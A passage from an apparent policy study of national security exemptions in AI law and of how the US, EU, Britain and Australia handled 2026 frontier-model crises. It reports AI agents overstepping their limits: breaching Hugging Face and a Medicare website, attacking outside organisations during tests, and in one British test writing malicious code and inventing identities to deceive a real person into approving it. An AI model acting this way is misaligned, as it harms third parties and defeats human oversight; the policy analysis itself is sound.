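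NSPM-11 assigns the work on standard tests for national security AI to the defence secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and to the director of national intelligence. It is not addressed to the commerce secretary and does not mention CAISI, so the centre has no stated role in the government's main policy on military and intelligence AI. This doesn't mean the government had stopped using CAISI, because Trump's order on testing new models gave the centre work under a separate arrangement.

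### Why legislators accept exemptions

One argument for exemptions is that few civilian regulators know how an air defence system should behave under attack. Recital 24 describes international law as a better framework for AI that uses lethal force. Regulatory delays could also lead to deaths. The Atlantic Council worries that, even with exemptions, civilian rules may raise the cost of military AI or limit what companies offer for sale, because the same technology is used in both markets.

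Secrecy is another serious concern, because if a law made every agency publish a description of its AI systems, an enemy would learn what those systems could detect. Legislators can address this without excluding the systems altogether. The AI Act requires police and border agencies to register many of their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Regulators with security clearances could keep a similar non-public register for some intelligence systems, but they would need secure offices and staff whom the agencies trusted.

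The strongest argument for the exemption is that EU governments were unwilling to accept an AI law that covered their armies and intelligence services, and a law that covers only commercial AI is much better than no law. The EU's treaties would also have given those governments good grounds to challenge a broader law. But this only justifies an exemption as wide as the agreement required. It does not justify leaving national security undefined or letting the agency that benefits from the exemption decide alone when it applies.

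Critics fear that governments will use these exemptions for matters such as border control. European governments have invoked national security to avoid oversight before. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over Pegasus, spyware that can take over a mobile phone, as an example. Exemptions also keep civilian regulators from learning about the most advanced uses of AI, so regulators may have little useful knowledge when an emergency begins.

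### Which exemptions can remove a whole model

National security exemptions depend on who uses the AI, what they use it for, which system it belongs to, or whether an official has certified that an exemption is necessary. Many laws combine these conditions. South Korea's exemption, for example, depends on purpose but leaves the details to a decree.

| Condition | Example | What can leave civilian control in a crisis |
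|---|---|---|
| User | The Defense Department and intelligence agencies need not list their uses of AI in the federal inventory | Whatever the exempt agency uses |
| Purpose | The EU's AI Act | Security uses, and the whole system if no civilian use remains |
| System | American national security systems | Each copy that officials put on an exempt network |
| Certification | A British minister's certificate under data protection law | Whatever the law lets the official certify |

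Suppose a country has a civilian AI regulator, and a company's new model turns out to be capable of shutting down hospital networks. The government wants its intelligence service to take over. If the law's national security exemption depends on who is using the model, the law doesn't restrict what the service does with its own copy, but the regulator keeps its authority over the company and everyone else. An exemption for particular systems has much the same effect. The regulator loses control of a copy on a classified network but keeps control of the version sold to the public.

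An exemption for models used exclusively for national security also preserves the regulator's authority at first, because the model has civilian customers. But the government can ban civilian sales under another law. If the intelligence service keeps using the model, national security becomes its only use, and the regulator may lose authority over it. A lasting version of the June ban, combined with continued use by American agencies, would have had this effect under a law worded like Europe's.

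Certification can be quicker, since it may need only a signature. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt industrial plants from limits on toxic pollution for up to two years at a time if he finds that the necessary technology is unavailable and that an exemption is in the country's national security interests. In April 2025 President Trump used this power to exempt dozens of coal-fired power stations from tighter limits on mercury and other pollutants. The environmental regulator kept its general authority over these ordinary commercial plants but could not enforce the tighter limits during the exemption. A similar clause in an AI law could let a president remove a commercial model from a regulator's control even if who used it and why stayed the same.

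Certification can be narrower than this. Under Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, a minister can certify that an exemption for certain personal data is necessary for national security. People directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which can cancel the certificate if the minister had no reasonable grounds for it. An AI law could similarly limit a certificate to a named use, give it an expiry date and require the minister to tell the regulator about it. The regulator would then know which use it could not oversee and when its oversight should resume.

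## The contest over who tests frontier AI in the United States

In 2026 the United States had a small body for evaluating AI, CAISI, but no AI regulator, so a national security exemption would not have mattered. After Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials that April, several parts of the government competed to control the testing of frontier AI, the most capable models. This episode is the closest there is to a direct test of what happens to a civilian AI body in a crisis.

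### CAISI before the executive order

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March because the company wanted limits on how the military used its models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director, according to ABC News.

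By early May the White House itself was running the response to Mythos. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that White House staff and the National Security Council were negotiating with the leading developers, who cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures. On 5 May CAISI announced its agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Days later CAISI staff had to take the announcement off the web without being told why.

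The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a three-way "knife fight" in these weeks. The Commerce Department wanted to keep testing at CAISI. Security officials wanted intelligence agencies to examine models before release, and the White House cyber office proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. A third, industry-friendly group wanted as little testing as possible.

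President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised the White House on AI, reportedly led the opposition. The draft would have asked developers to give the government a model 90 days early, and the version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30. If a company releases a new model every three months, a 90-day review would take up the entire time between releases. Sacks called the change a "game changer", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

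The Next Web also reported that the cancelled draft gave CAISI a formal mandate. That is doubtful, because the signed order is nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*) and doesn't mention CAISI.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up two linked procedures. The first requires officials to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process", secret tests of how well a model can attack computers. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

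The second is a voluntary programme. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can let the government use the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as banks or power companies that need time to repair their systems. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
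|---|---|---|
| Create the secret tests and the voluntary programme | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The White House chief of staff (through the cyber director), the president's science adviser and NIST |
| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | The cyber director, the science adviser, CISA and, as appropriate, other Defense Department officials |
| Run a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws | The Treasury | The cyber director, the NSA and CISA |

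NIST, CAISI's parent body, must be consulted about the design of the tests but need not be consulted about which models they cover. The key sentence, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", leaves unclear whether the determination is the general threshold or the label on a particular model. In either case, an intelligence agency decides, and no civilian testing body is guaranteed a chance to object.

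Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, pointed out that a company cannot refuse the label even if it refuses to hand over its model. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but an NSA finding that a model is unusually good at hacking would give officials a strong reason to use another law against it.

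The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials cannot cite that section as the legal basis for a licensing scheme, but they keep whatever powers other laws give them. The clause is therefore narrower than the ban on licensing that some press reports describe. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models.

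The order also provided no new money, and developers could stay out, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The tests concern only hacking, so they would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers, although officials were worried about biological weapons too.

### CAISI during the June ban

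On 9 June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including White House cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, adds that CAISI could still test models and share results inside government. Some officials complained that the order gave other agencies work that CAISI was already doing.

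The instruction harmed security as well as openness. CAISI had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describing weaknesses that made the models risky for American businesses to adopt. In a letter to the White House, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but asked officials to let CAISI keep publishing such work where possible.

Three days after the *Journal*'s report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days. The directive was a private "is-informed" letter from the department's export-control bureau, as Schneider (2026) reports in *Emergency Pod*. Its licence requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

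CAISI was close to these events but had little influence on them. It seems to have tested the model only days before the ban, and Fall was briefed on the model's abilities. He met Anthropic and other officials for technical talks on the Monday after the directive, when the models were already offline. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who had weighed in on the response, including Cairncross, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. None worked for the Pentagon or an intelligence agency.

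The ban also temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). If the NSA had planned the ban to get control of the model, it would presumably have kept its own access.

Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while an official at the National Economic Council argued for terms easier on the industry. None of them could cite an agreed test that Anthropic had to pass.

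In late June the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners. The executive order had called for voluntary cooperation, but within a month officials were approving users one by one, as 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. OpenAI released the models publicly in July.

### The framework of August

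The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was finished. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review it. Afterwards it was unclear whether the text was final, and some participants were still discussing another meeting. On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished.

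Keeping the tests secret is easier to defend than keeping the procedure secret. If developers knew which hacking tasks the NSA used, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn something from the tasks. But a rule about when a company must submit a model, or how long officials may keep it, would help a hacker very little. In 2020 the FDA told vaccine makers about its two-month safety condition in advance, so they could plan for it. AI companies that were not at the August meeting could not plan in the same way.

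Officials told the companies that the tests would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Cairncross said that month that the administration wanted the rest of the world to adopt American open models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Delaying these models could have helped Chinese competitors. But the exclusion makes little sense for security, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a company can switch off a model on its own servers.

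Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick led the work together, with no single official in charge. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking how it judged models and what had justified the ban on Anthropic's. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described the arrangement as soft compliance, in which companies can formally decline but have no real room to do so once the White House considers a model a security risk.

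On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He didn't say whether any developer had yet given the agency an unreleased model. "Access" could mean anything from a subscription to a copy on the NSA's own computers. The NSA wants these models for more than safety testing. *The New York Times* reported that month that the agency was already using Mythos experimentally to probe American military networks, and to see how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

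That creates much the same conflict of interest that the NSA had over cryptographic standards. An agency that wants to use a model against foreign networks may be reluctant to see the model's abilities reduced or the flaws it finds repaired. The order partly guards against this by putting the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for repairing flaws, but it doesn't require the NSA to report everything it finds.

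### A task force under the director of national intelligence

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House, promising stronger internal controls and independent audits. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the accord a self-regulatory framework.

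On 4 October Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It would coordinate the whole federal effort on AI and report to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vance and Bessent also joined, Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

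An intelligence official now had the most prominent federal job in AI policy, but the task force was not an intelligence agency. Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term. His three vice chairs were Emil Michael from the Pentagon, Scott Kupor from the government's personnel office and Andrew Ferguson from the Federal Trade Commission, a civilian regulator that polices deceptive business practices. Michael had called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a liar during the Pentagon's dispute with the company, so Anthropic had some reason to doubt that the task force would treat it neutrally.

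CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, also moved closer to the president. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political aides would alter or hold back findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more money and attention. The critics' fear is hard to check because the arrangement is informal and no document sets out what the White House may change.

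In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the promises they had made in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should have hired an outside auditor, formed an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announced a timetable for technical controls.
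- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies choose their own auditors, and the audits don't have to be finished by any set date. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31.

The NSA may meanwhile have been exercising much stronger control in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. VandeHei writes that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and had asked companies to pause mathematical research that might help to break encryption. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the cooperation over encryption. The NSA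 denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but did not say whether it had asked companies to pause the research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

VandeHei's account is plausible given what happened to GPT-5.6, but he doesn't name the models or explain what would have happened to a company that refused. A request from the NSA differs from an order, though a nervous executive might treat them alike.

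### The arguments for each side

The case for intelligence-led testing is strongest on hacking. According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters site. CAISI has roughly 30 staff, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Testers also need secret information about how Chinese and American military networks are defended to judge whether a model could break into them.

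Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to see frontier models early, but he also wanted the Commerce Department involved, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). His position seems right. The NSA's need to know what a model can do is a good reason to give it early access, but not to let it decide alone what everyone else may learn.

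CAISI's supporters can also cite its expertise. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as people intend, and Transformer reports that many in Washington rate its technical talent highly. Such expertise helps with questions the NSA has less reason to study, such as whether a model deceives its users. But the safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found fewer, or reported them only inside government.

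Commerce officials predicted that if testing moved to the intelligence agencies, companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and other countries would see American safety tests as a weapon. OpenAI also wanted a stronger CAISI.

The evidence so far counts against the first prediction. Months after the NSA got its new role, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told both the NSA and CAISI about their progress on the mathematics behind encryption. But these companies had seen the government shut down their own or a competitor's models in June, so they may have cooperated out of fear. Companies that cooperate out of fear will probably answer the questions officials ask and volunteer little else.

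The second prediction is harder to judge. Rasser argues that allies increasingly see American export controls as unpredictable and weaponised. If he is right, the Commerce Department itself did some of the damage it had warned about, because foreign customers who lost Fable 5 overnight had no reason to care that the letter came from a civilian department.

### Which of Allison's models fits

Allison's rational-actor model explains the NSA's part in the executive order fairly well. The government feared AI hacking and gave the job of measuring that danger to its best hackers. The model explains the government's other decisions that year less well. A government trying to protect its networks would be unlikely to cut off part of the NSA from Mythos, exempt the models that nobody can recall after release, or stop publishing the flaws in Chinese models. Each decision might serve another goal,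 such as promoting American exports, but together they don't look like one consistent plan.

Organisational routines explain the form of the June ban, and perhaps the one-by-one approval of GPT-5.6's users, which resembles export licensing. They don't explain who was given the testing work. CAISI already had a working procedure and agreements with the main developers, but the president told three other bodies, including the Treasury, to design a new process within 60 days.

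The bureaucratic-politics model fits this contest best. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a Politico report that divides Trump's advisers into three camps. Sacks wanted to leave developers alone, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted tighter restrictions, and Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give early access to their models. The order largely followed Wiles and Bessent, with a concession to Sacks on the 30 days. It also gave Bessent's Treasury a leading role that the department's ordinary work doesn't explain. CAISI had no comparable ally, and the president's aides had just dismissed its director.

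There are two reasons for caution. Most of this evidence comes from anonymous insiders, who are more likely to tell reporters about a fight than about a meeting in which everyone agreed. Krasner's objection to Allison also applies, since Trump was more than one bargainer among several. He cancelled the May signing himself and chose Clayton to lead the task force. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI "almost certainly" influenced that choice, which would make expertise one reason for it. But the director of national intelligence doesn't run the NSA from day to day, so Trump could have used its expertise without putting Clayton in charge.

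### Civilian decisions and intelligence work

The struggle of 2026 was more than a contest between civilians and the security agencies. Civilian officials made the most drastic decision, the June ban, and Bessent was involved at nearly every stage.

The security side was also divided. While the Pentagon fought Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, the NSA, part of the same department, negotiated exceptions so it could keep using Anthropic's models.

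The clearest change over these months was that decisions moved into the White House. Its aides suppressed CAISI's reports, negotiated with developers and kept the framework secret. They gave the NSA much of the technical work, and the president later put an intelligence official in charge of coordination. The ban ended after 18 days, while the NSA's role in testing lasted and perhaps grew, which supports part of Leicht's prediction. But a president's aides can take that role away as quickly as they gave it, because no statute puts either the NSA or CAISI in charge of AI models.

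The division of labour also resembles what Halperin would have expected. The NSA got the hacking tests, which are close to its usual work. It showed no public interest in auditing companies' internal controls, which private auditors and company boards are supposed to do, or in the effects of chatbots on children, which the executive order does not mention.

### What the missing regulator leaves open

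Because CAISI had no power to compel anyone, its treatment is some evidence about whether leaders give the job to the competent body, but almost none about whether they would bypass a body whose consent they legally needed. The surveillance court and the FDA remain better evidence on the second question.

Advocates of a regulator can argue that CAISI lost because it was weak, and that is quite likely part of the explanation. Officials could ignore its tests in June at no legal risk. If a law had required a written finding from CAISI before anyone withdrew a model, Fall's technical meeting would have had to come before the directive, or officials would have had to break the law.

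But even with a regulator, the Commerce Department would have kept its power over exports. Unless Congress had said which law took priority, Lutnick could have sent the same letter while the regulator was still reading Amazon's report. The administration was also hostile to AI regulation and to one of the main developers. A president who dismissed CAISI's director after four days might have appointed an obedient regulator or left the post empty. The events of 2026 cannot show which of these outcomes was more likely, because Congress had never given anyone the powers in question.

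### Who decided, and who could object

| | The June ban | Tests under the executive order | The September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Bessent, Wiles, Cairncross and other senior officials | The NSA's director, on which models the government treats as covered | The White House and six companies |
| Who carried it out | The Commerce Department and Anthropic | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with developers that volunteer | The companies and the auditors they hire |
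| Who saw the information | Amazon and a few officials, with few details for Anthropic | Officials with clearance, and developers when officials think it appropriate | Mainly the companies, their boards and their auditors |
| Who could contest it | Nobody beforehand, though companies could sue afterwards | Developers could refuse access but not the label | Nobody outside could enforce the promises |

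Legion LegalTech, a customer that relied on Anthropic's models, filed the first lawsuit against the June ban on 23 June, arguing that no statute allowed the directive. One difficulty for the government is that when a foreigner types a question into a model on an American server, the answer leaves the country but the software does not. Legion also invoked the doctrine that Congress must clearly authorise executive decisions of great economic importance, which the Supreme Court had considered in February when it struck down Trump's emergency tariffs. The government lifted the ban a week after Legion sued.

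Lawsuits can work even against the military. In the dispute over the supply-chain label, a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. But that label was a formal, public decision. A developer that delays a model after a private call from the NSA has no order to challenge in court, and it may need the same officials' goodwill when its next model is ready.

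## The same AI shocks in Europe, Britain and Australia

Other governments had to respond to the same AI models as the United States, but with different institutions. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the European Union had a regulator whose main powers would not start until August. Britain had a well-funded evaluation body, and Australia had recently set one up.

A second shock followed that summer. Some AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, broke into other organisations' systems during their developers' tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September OpenAI told the Australian government that an agent had also broken into a government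 website.

### The European Union before and after August

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The EU's rules for their developers applied from August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year for its full investigative powers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely until then on alerts from a panel of independent scientists.

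Mythos appeared during that year, so the Commission depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Commission's requests for information and access would become mandatory in August. The AI Office was well staffed, with more than 140 people, and its safety unit of over 40 was larger than the whole of CAISI. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen called the Commission's response "immediate", but the response she described was mostly consultation with governments, AI companies and industry.

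Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including the extra duties on the most advanced ones (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission can demand documents, examine a model, restrict its sale in Europe and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. The maximum fine for a company with yearly sales of $30 billion would be $900 million.

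The Commission first used these powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 9 October it called a special meeting of its scientific panel about models escaping human control. That month it also sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), and without the new powers it could only have asked again.

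The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission sent its questions about three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and any formal case would open at least five months after the disclosure. That is slow compared with the American ban, which came a day after Amazon's warning. But the Commission was investigating a past event, and nobody was waiting for it to decide whether a model could stay online.

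### Whether the AI Act covers tests that go wrong

Several lawyers think the Commission has no case, because both companies' breaches happened during testing and the AI Act has a research exemption. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews also says the inquiry raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from tests.

The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but that probably won't help the Commission much. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape is not much like one.

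People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents might instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's text gives this argument some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The companies can reply that the exemption removes development work from the whole Act, including that duty. Whether the incidents count may also depend on the model involved, since the exemption ends once a model is on the market.

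If the companies are right, the EU's regulator can fine a developer over a product but cannot act on the tests in which these breaches began. The military exemption would not be the cause of this gap. Because of the gap, the regulator would also learn late about dangers in models that companies use only internally.

### Britain's evaluation body

Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. The two differ mainly in their resources and political connections.

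Sources disagree about how much more funding the British institute has than CAISI. ABC News figures from November 2026 imply a British budget of about $80 million a year, eight times CAISI's $10 million. A few months earlier, Transformer estimated that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer included half of a two-year, $10 million loan in CAISI's budget, bringing it to about $15 million, so its estimate implies a British budget of somewhat under $90 million. Most of the disagreement is therefore about CAISI's budget. By either estimate, Britain spends several times as much as the United States on testing models, most of which are American.

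The institute also has better access to political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. It is connected to GCHQ through its interim director and its work with the National Cyber Security Centre. A British prime minister worried about Mythos could therefore get advice from the institute without going through a rival department.

It is unclear who in the British government acted on the weaknesses that the institute found in Mythos. Transformer describes the institute as influential across government and says it contributes to regulation, but does not identify a decision that followed from the Mythos tests. The institute could report weaknesses to Anthropic, which decided what to do about them.

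In August the institute disclosed that AI agents had acted without authorisation in its own tests. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that the institute put agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a fictional cybersecurity exercise 122 times. Ten of the runs (about 8 per cent) involved unauthorised actions. There were 19 in all, 17 of them by Anthropic's agent. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a real person to approve it. The institute found no harm outside the tests. It had given the agents internet access as part of its normal procedure, so they did not have to break out of the test environment to get online.

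This embarrassed a body whose job is to find dangerous behaviour safely, but it still published the results and named the models. Anthropic then began its own investigation, and OpenAI published details of what its agent had done. CAISI, by contrast, was no longer publishing its evaluations. So an agency with close ties to the intelligence services may tell the public more than one without them, and the attitude of the politicians above it matters at least as much as those ties.

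### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia had no AI regulator. In April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) still described existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI's risks, supported by its new AI Safety Institute. By late May, the Australian Signals Directorate, a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, had advised departments to fix basic weaknesses before buying AI for cyber defence, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

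The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, changed direction in July, before he knew of any breach. In a speech at the University of Sydney (2026), he announced mandatory national standards and an Office of AI in his own department. The government planned to legislate early in 2027.

By then an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with data from the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government later gave parliament. On 19 June an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It first failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then hacked the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data.

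OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but OpenAI did not report it to Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later and spent several days confirming the flaw. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days between the breach and the point at which these offices knew of it.

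The government moved faster once Albanese knew. He revealed the breach on 23 September while at the United Nations General Assembly, and said nobody was believed to have lost personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The Signals Directorate was investigating (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). Within a week the government had ordered departments to check their outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026).

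Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review with the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI, Services Australia and the cyber coordinator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that the government's procedures worked well against malicious hackers but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind, so they did not consider its wider consequences early on. An AI regulator might have done better, but only if somebody had told it about the incident, and a security team that treats an AI agent as an ordinary software flaw has no reason to call an AI specialist.

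On 10 November ministers announced they would create an AI safety regulator. It could penalise companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The industry department's AI Safety Institute would test the models. The ministers went further than their officials' review, which had advised the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting.

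This fits Kingdon's account of a policy window unusually well. Albanese already had a plan for mandatory standards when the breach gave him a vivid reason to strengthen it. If the breach had happened a year earlier, it might have led to much weaker measures. But Parliament has not yet passed the law, and industry will have months to lobby over the details.

### Who decided, and who could object

| | European Union | Britain | Australia |
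|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Commission, on what to ask and whether to open a case | The institute, on what to test and publish, and developers, on access and repairs | The prime minister and other ministers |
| Who carried it out | The AI Office, with companies that had to answer | The institute and the developers | Services Australia, the Signals Directorate and the prime minister's department |
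| Who saw the information | The companies and the AI Office, with the public learning only the general topics | The institute and the developers, with a public account of the August incidents | OpenAI, then Services Australia, then senior officials and the public |
| Who could contest it | The companies, during proceedings and in the EU's courts | Developers, by refusing access | Parliament, through questions and requests for documents |

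Australia's parliament got its information only after the main decisions had been made. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence, and the government released almost 100 pages on 23 November. At first it withheld the full review, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons.

### What else differed

The leading developers are American, which limits what other governments can do. Even a European regulator with full powers could not have made Anthropic keep Fable 5 running after Washington's order in June. The Australian review advised the government to encourage AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them. When a government lacks that leverage, its civilian and security agencies have fewer decisions to fight over.

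The EU is a particularly weak test of whether a civilian regulator can keep control. Its member states are responsible for national security, and it has no intelligence service comparable to the NSA that could take over the AI Office's work. If the French or German services were making their own arrangements with developers, we would learn nothing about them from the Commission's inquiry.

The stakes were also lower. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and the British institute found no harm outside its tests. None of the three governments had to decide overnight whether to stop a model that might soon break into banks. Their leaders apparently bypassed no one, but they had little reason to, so this is only weak evidence about what they would do in a worse crisis.

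The most useful comparison may be within the EU. The same office dealt with some of the same companies before and after August, but only afterwards could it require answers when voluntary documents were not enough. The comparison is imperfect because the incidents were different, but it still supports the case for giving a regulator the power to demand information, as does Australia's experience. OpenAI had no duty to report the Medicare breach quickly, and it waited 29 days after documenting the breach before writing to a public inbox.

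Britain and Australia also give some reason to doubt Leicht's prediction that security agencies will take over whatever institutions a country has built. The British institute had no more legal power than CAISI, but it had far more money and a government that wanted its advice, and it kept publishing. In Australia, the Signals Directorate investigated the breach, but the prime minister's department led the review, and the government responded by proposing a civilian regulator. The prediction might still prove right in the United States, where the NSA is much larger and the developers are under the government's jurisdiction.

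## Emergency powers written in advance

Australia intends to write its new regulator's powers into law before the next AI incident. Several members of the US Congress want to settle in advance who could halt a dangerous model, for how long and with what right of appeal. Scholars have long disagreed about whether frightened leaders follow such rules.

### Four views of emergency law

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, thinks such rules can hold if emergency powers expire quickly. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposed that after a major terrorist attack the president could act alone for a week or two, until Congress had time to vote. A simple majority could then keep the powers in force for about two months. Renewing them for another two months would require 60 per cent of the vote, the two months after that 70 per cent, and every later renewal 80 per cent. From about the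 seventh month, 21 of the 100 senators could therefore end the emergency by voting against renewal.

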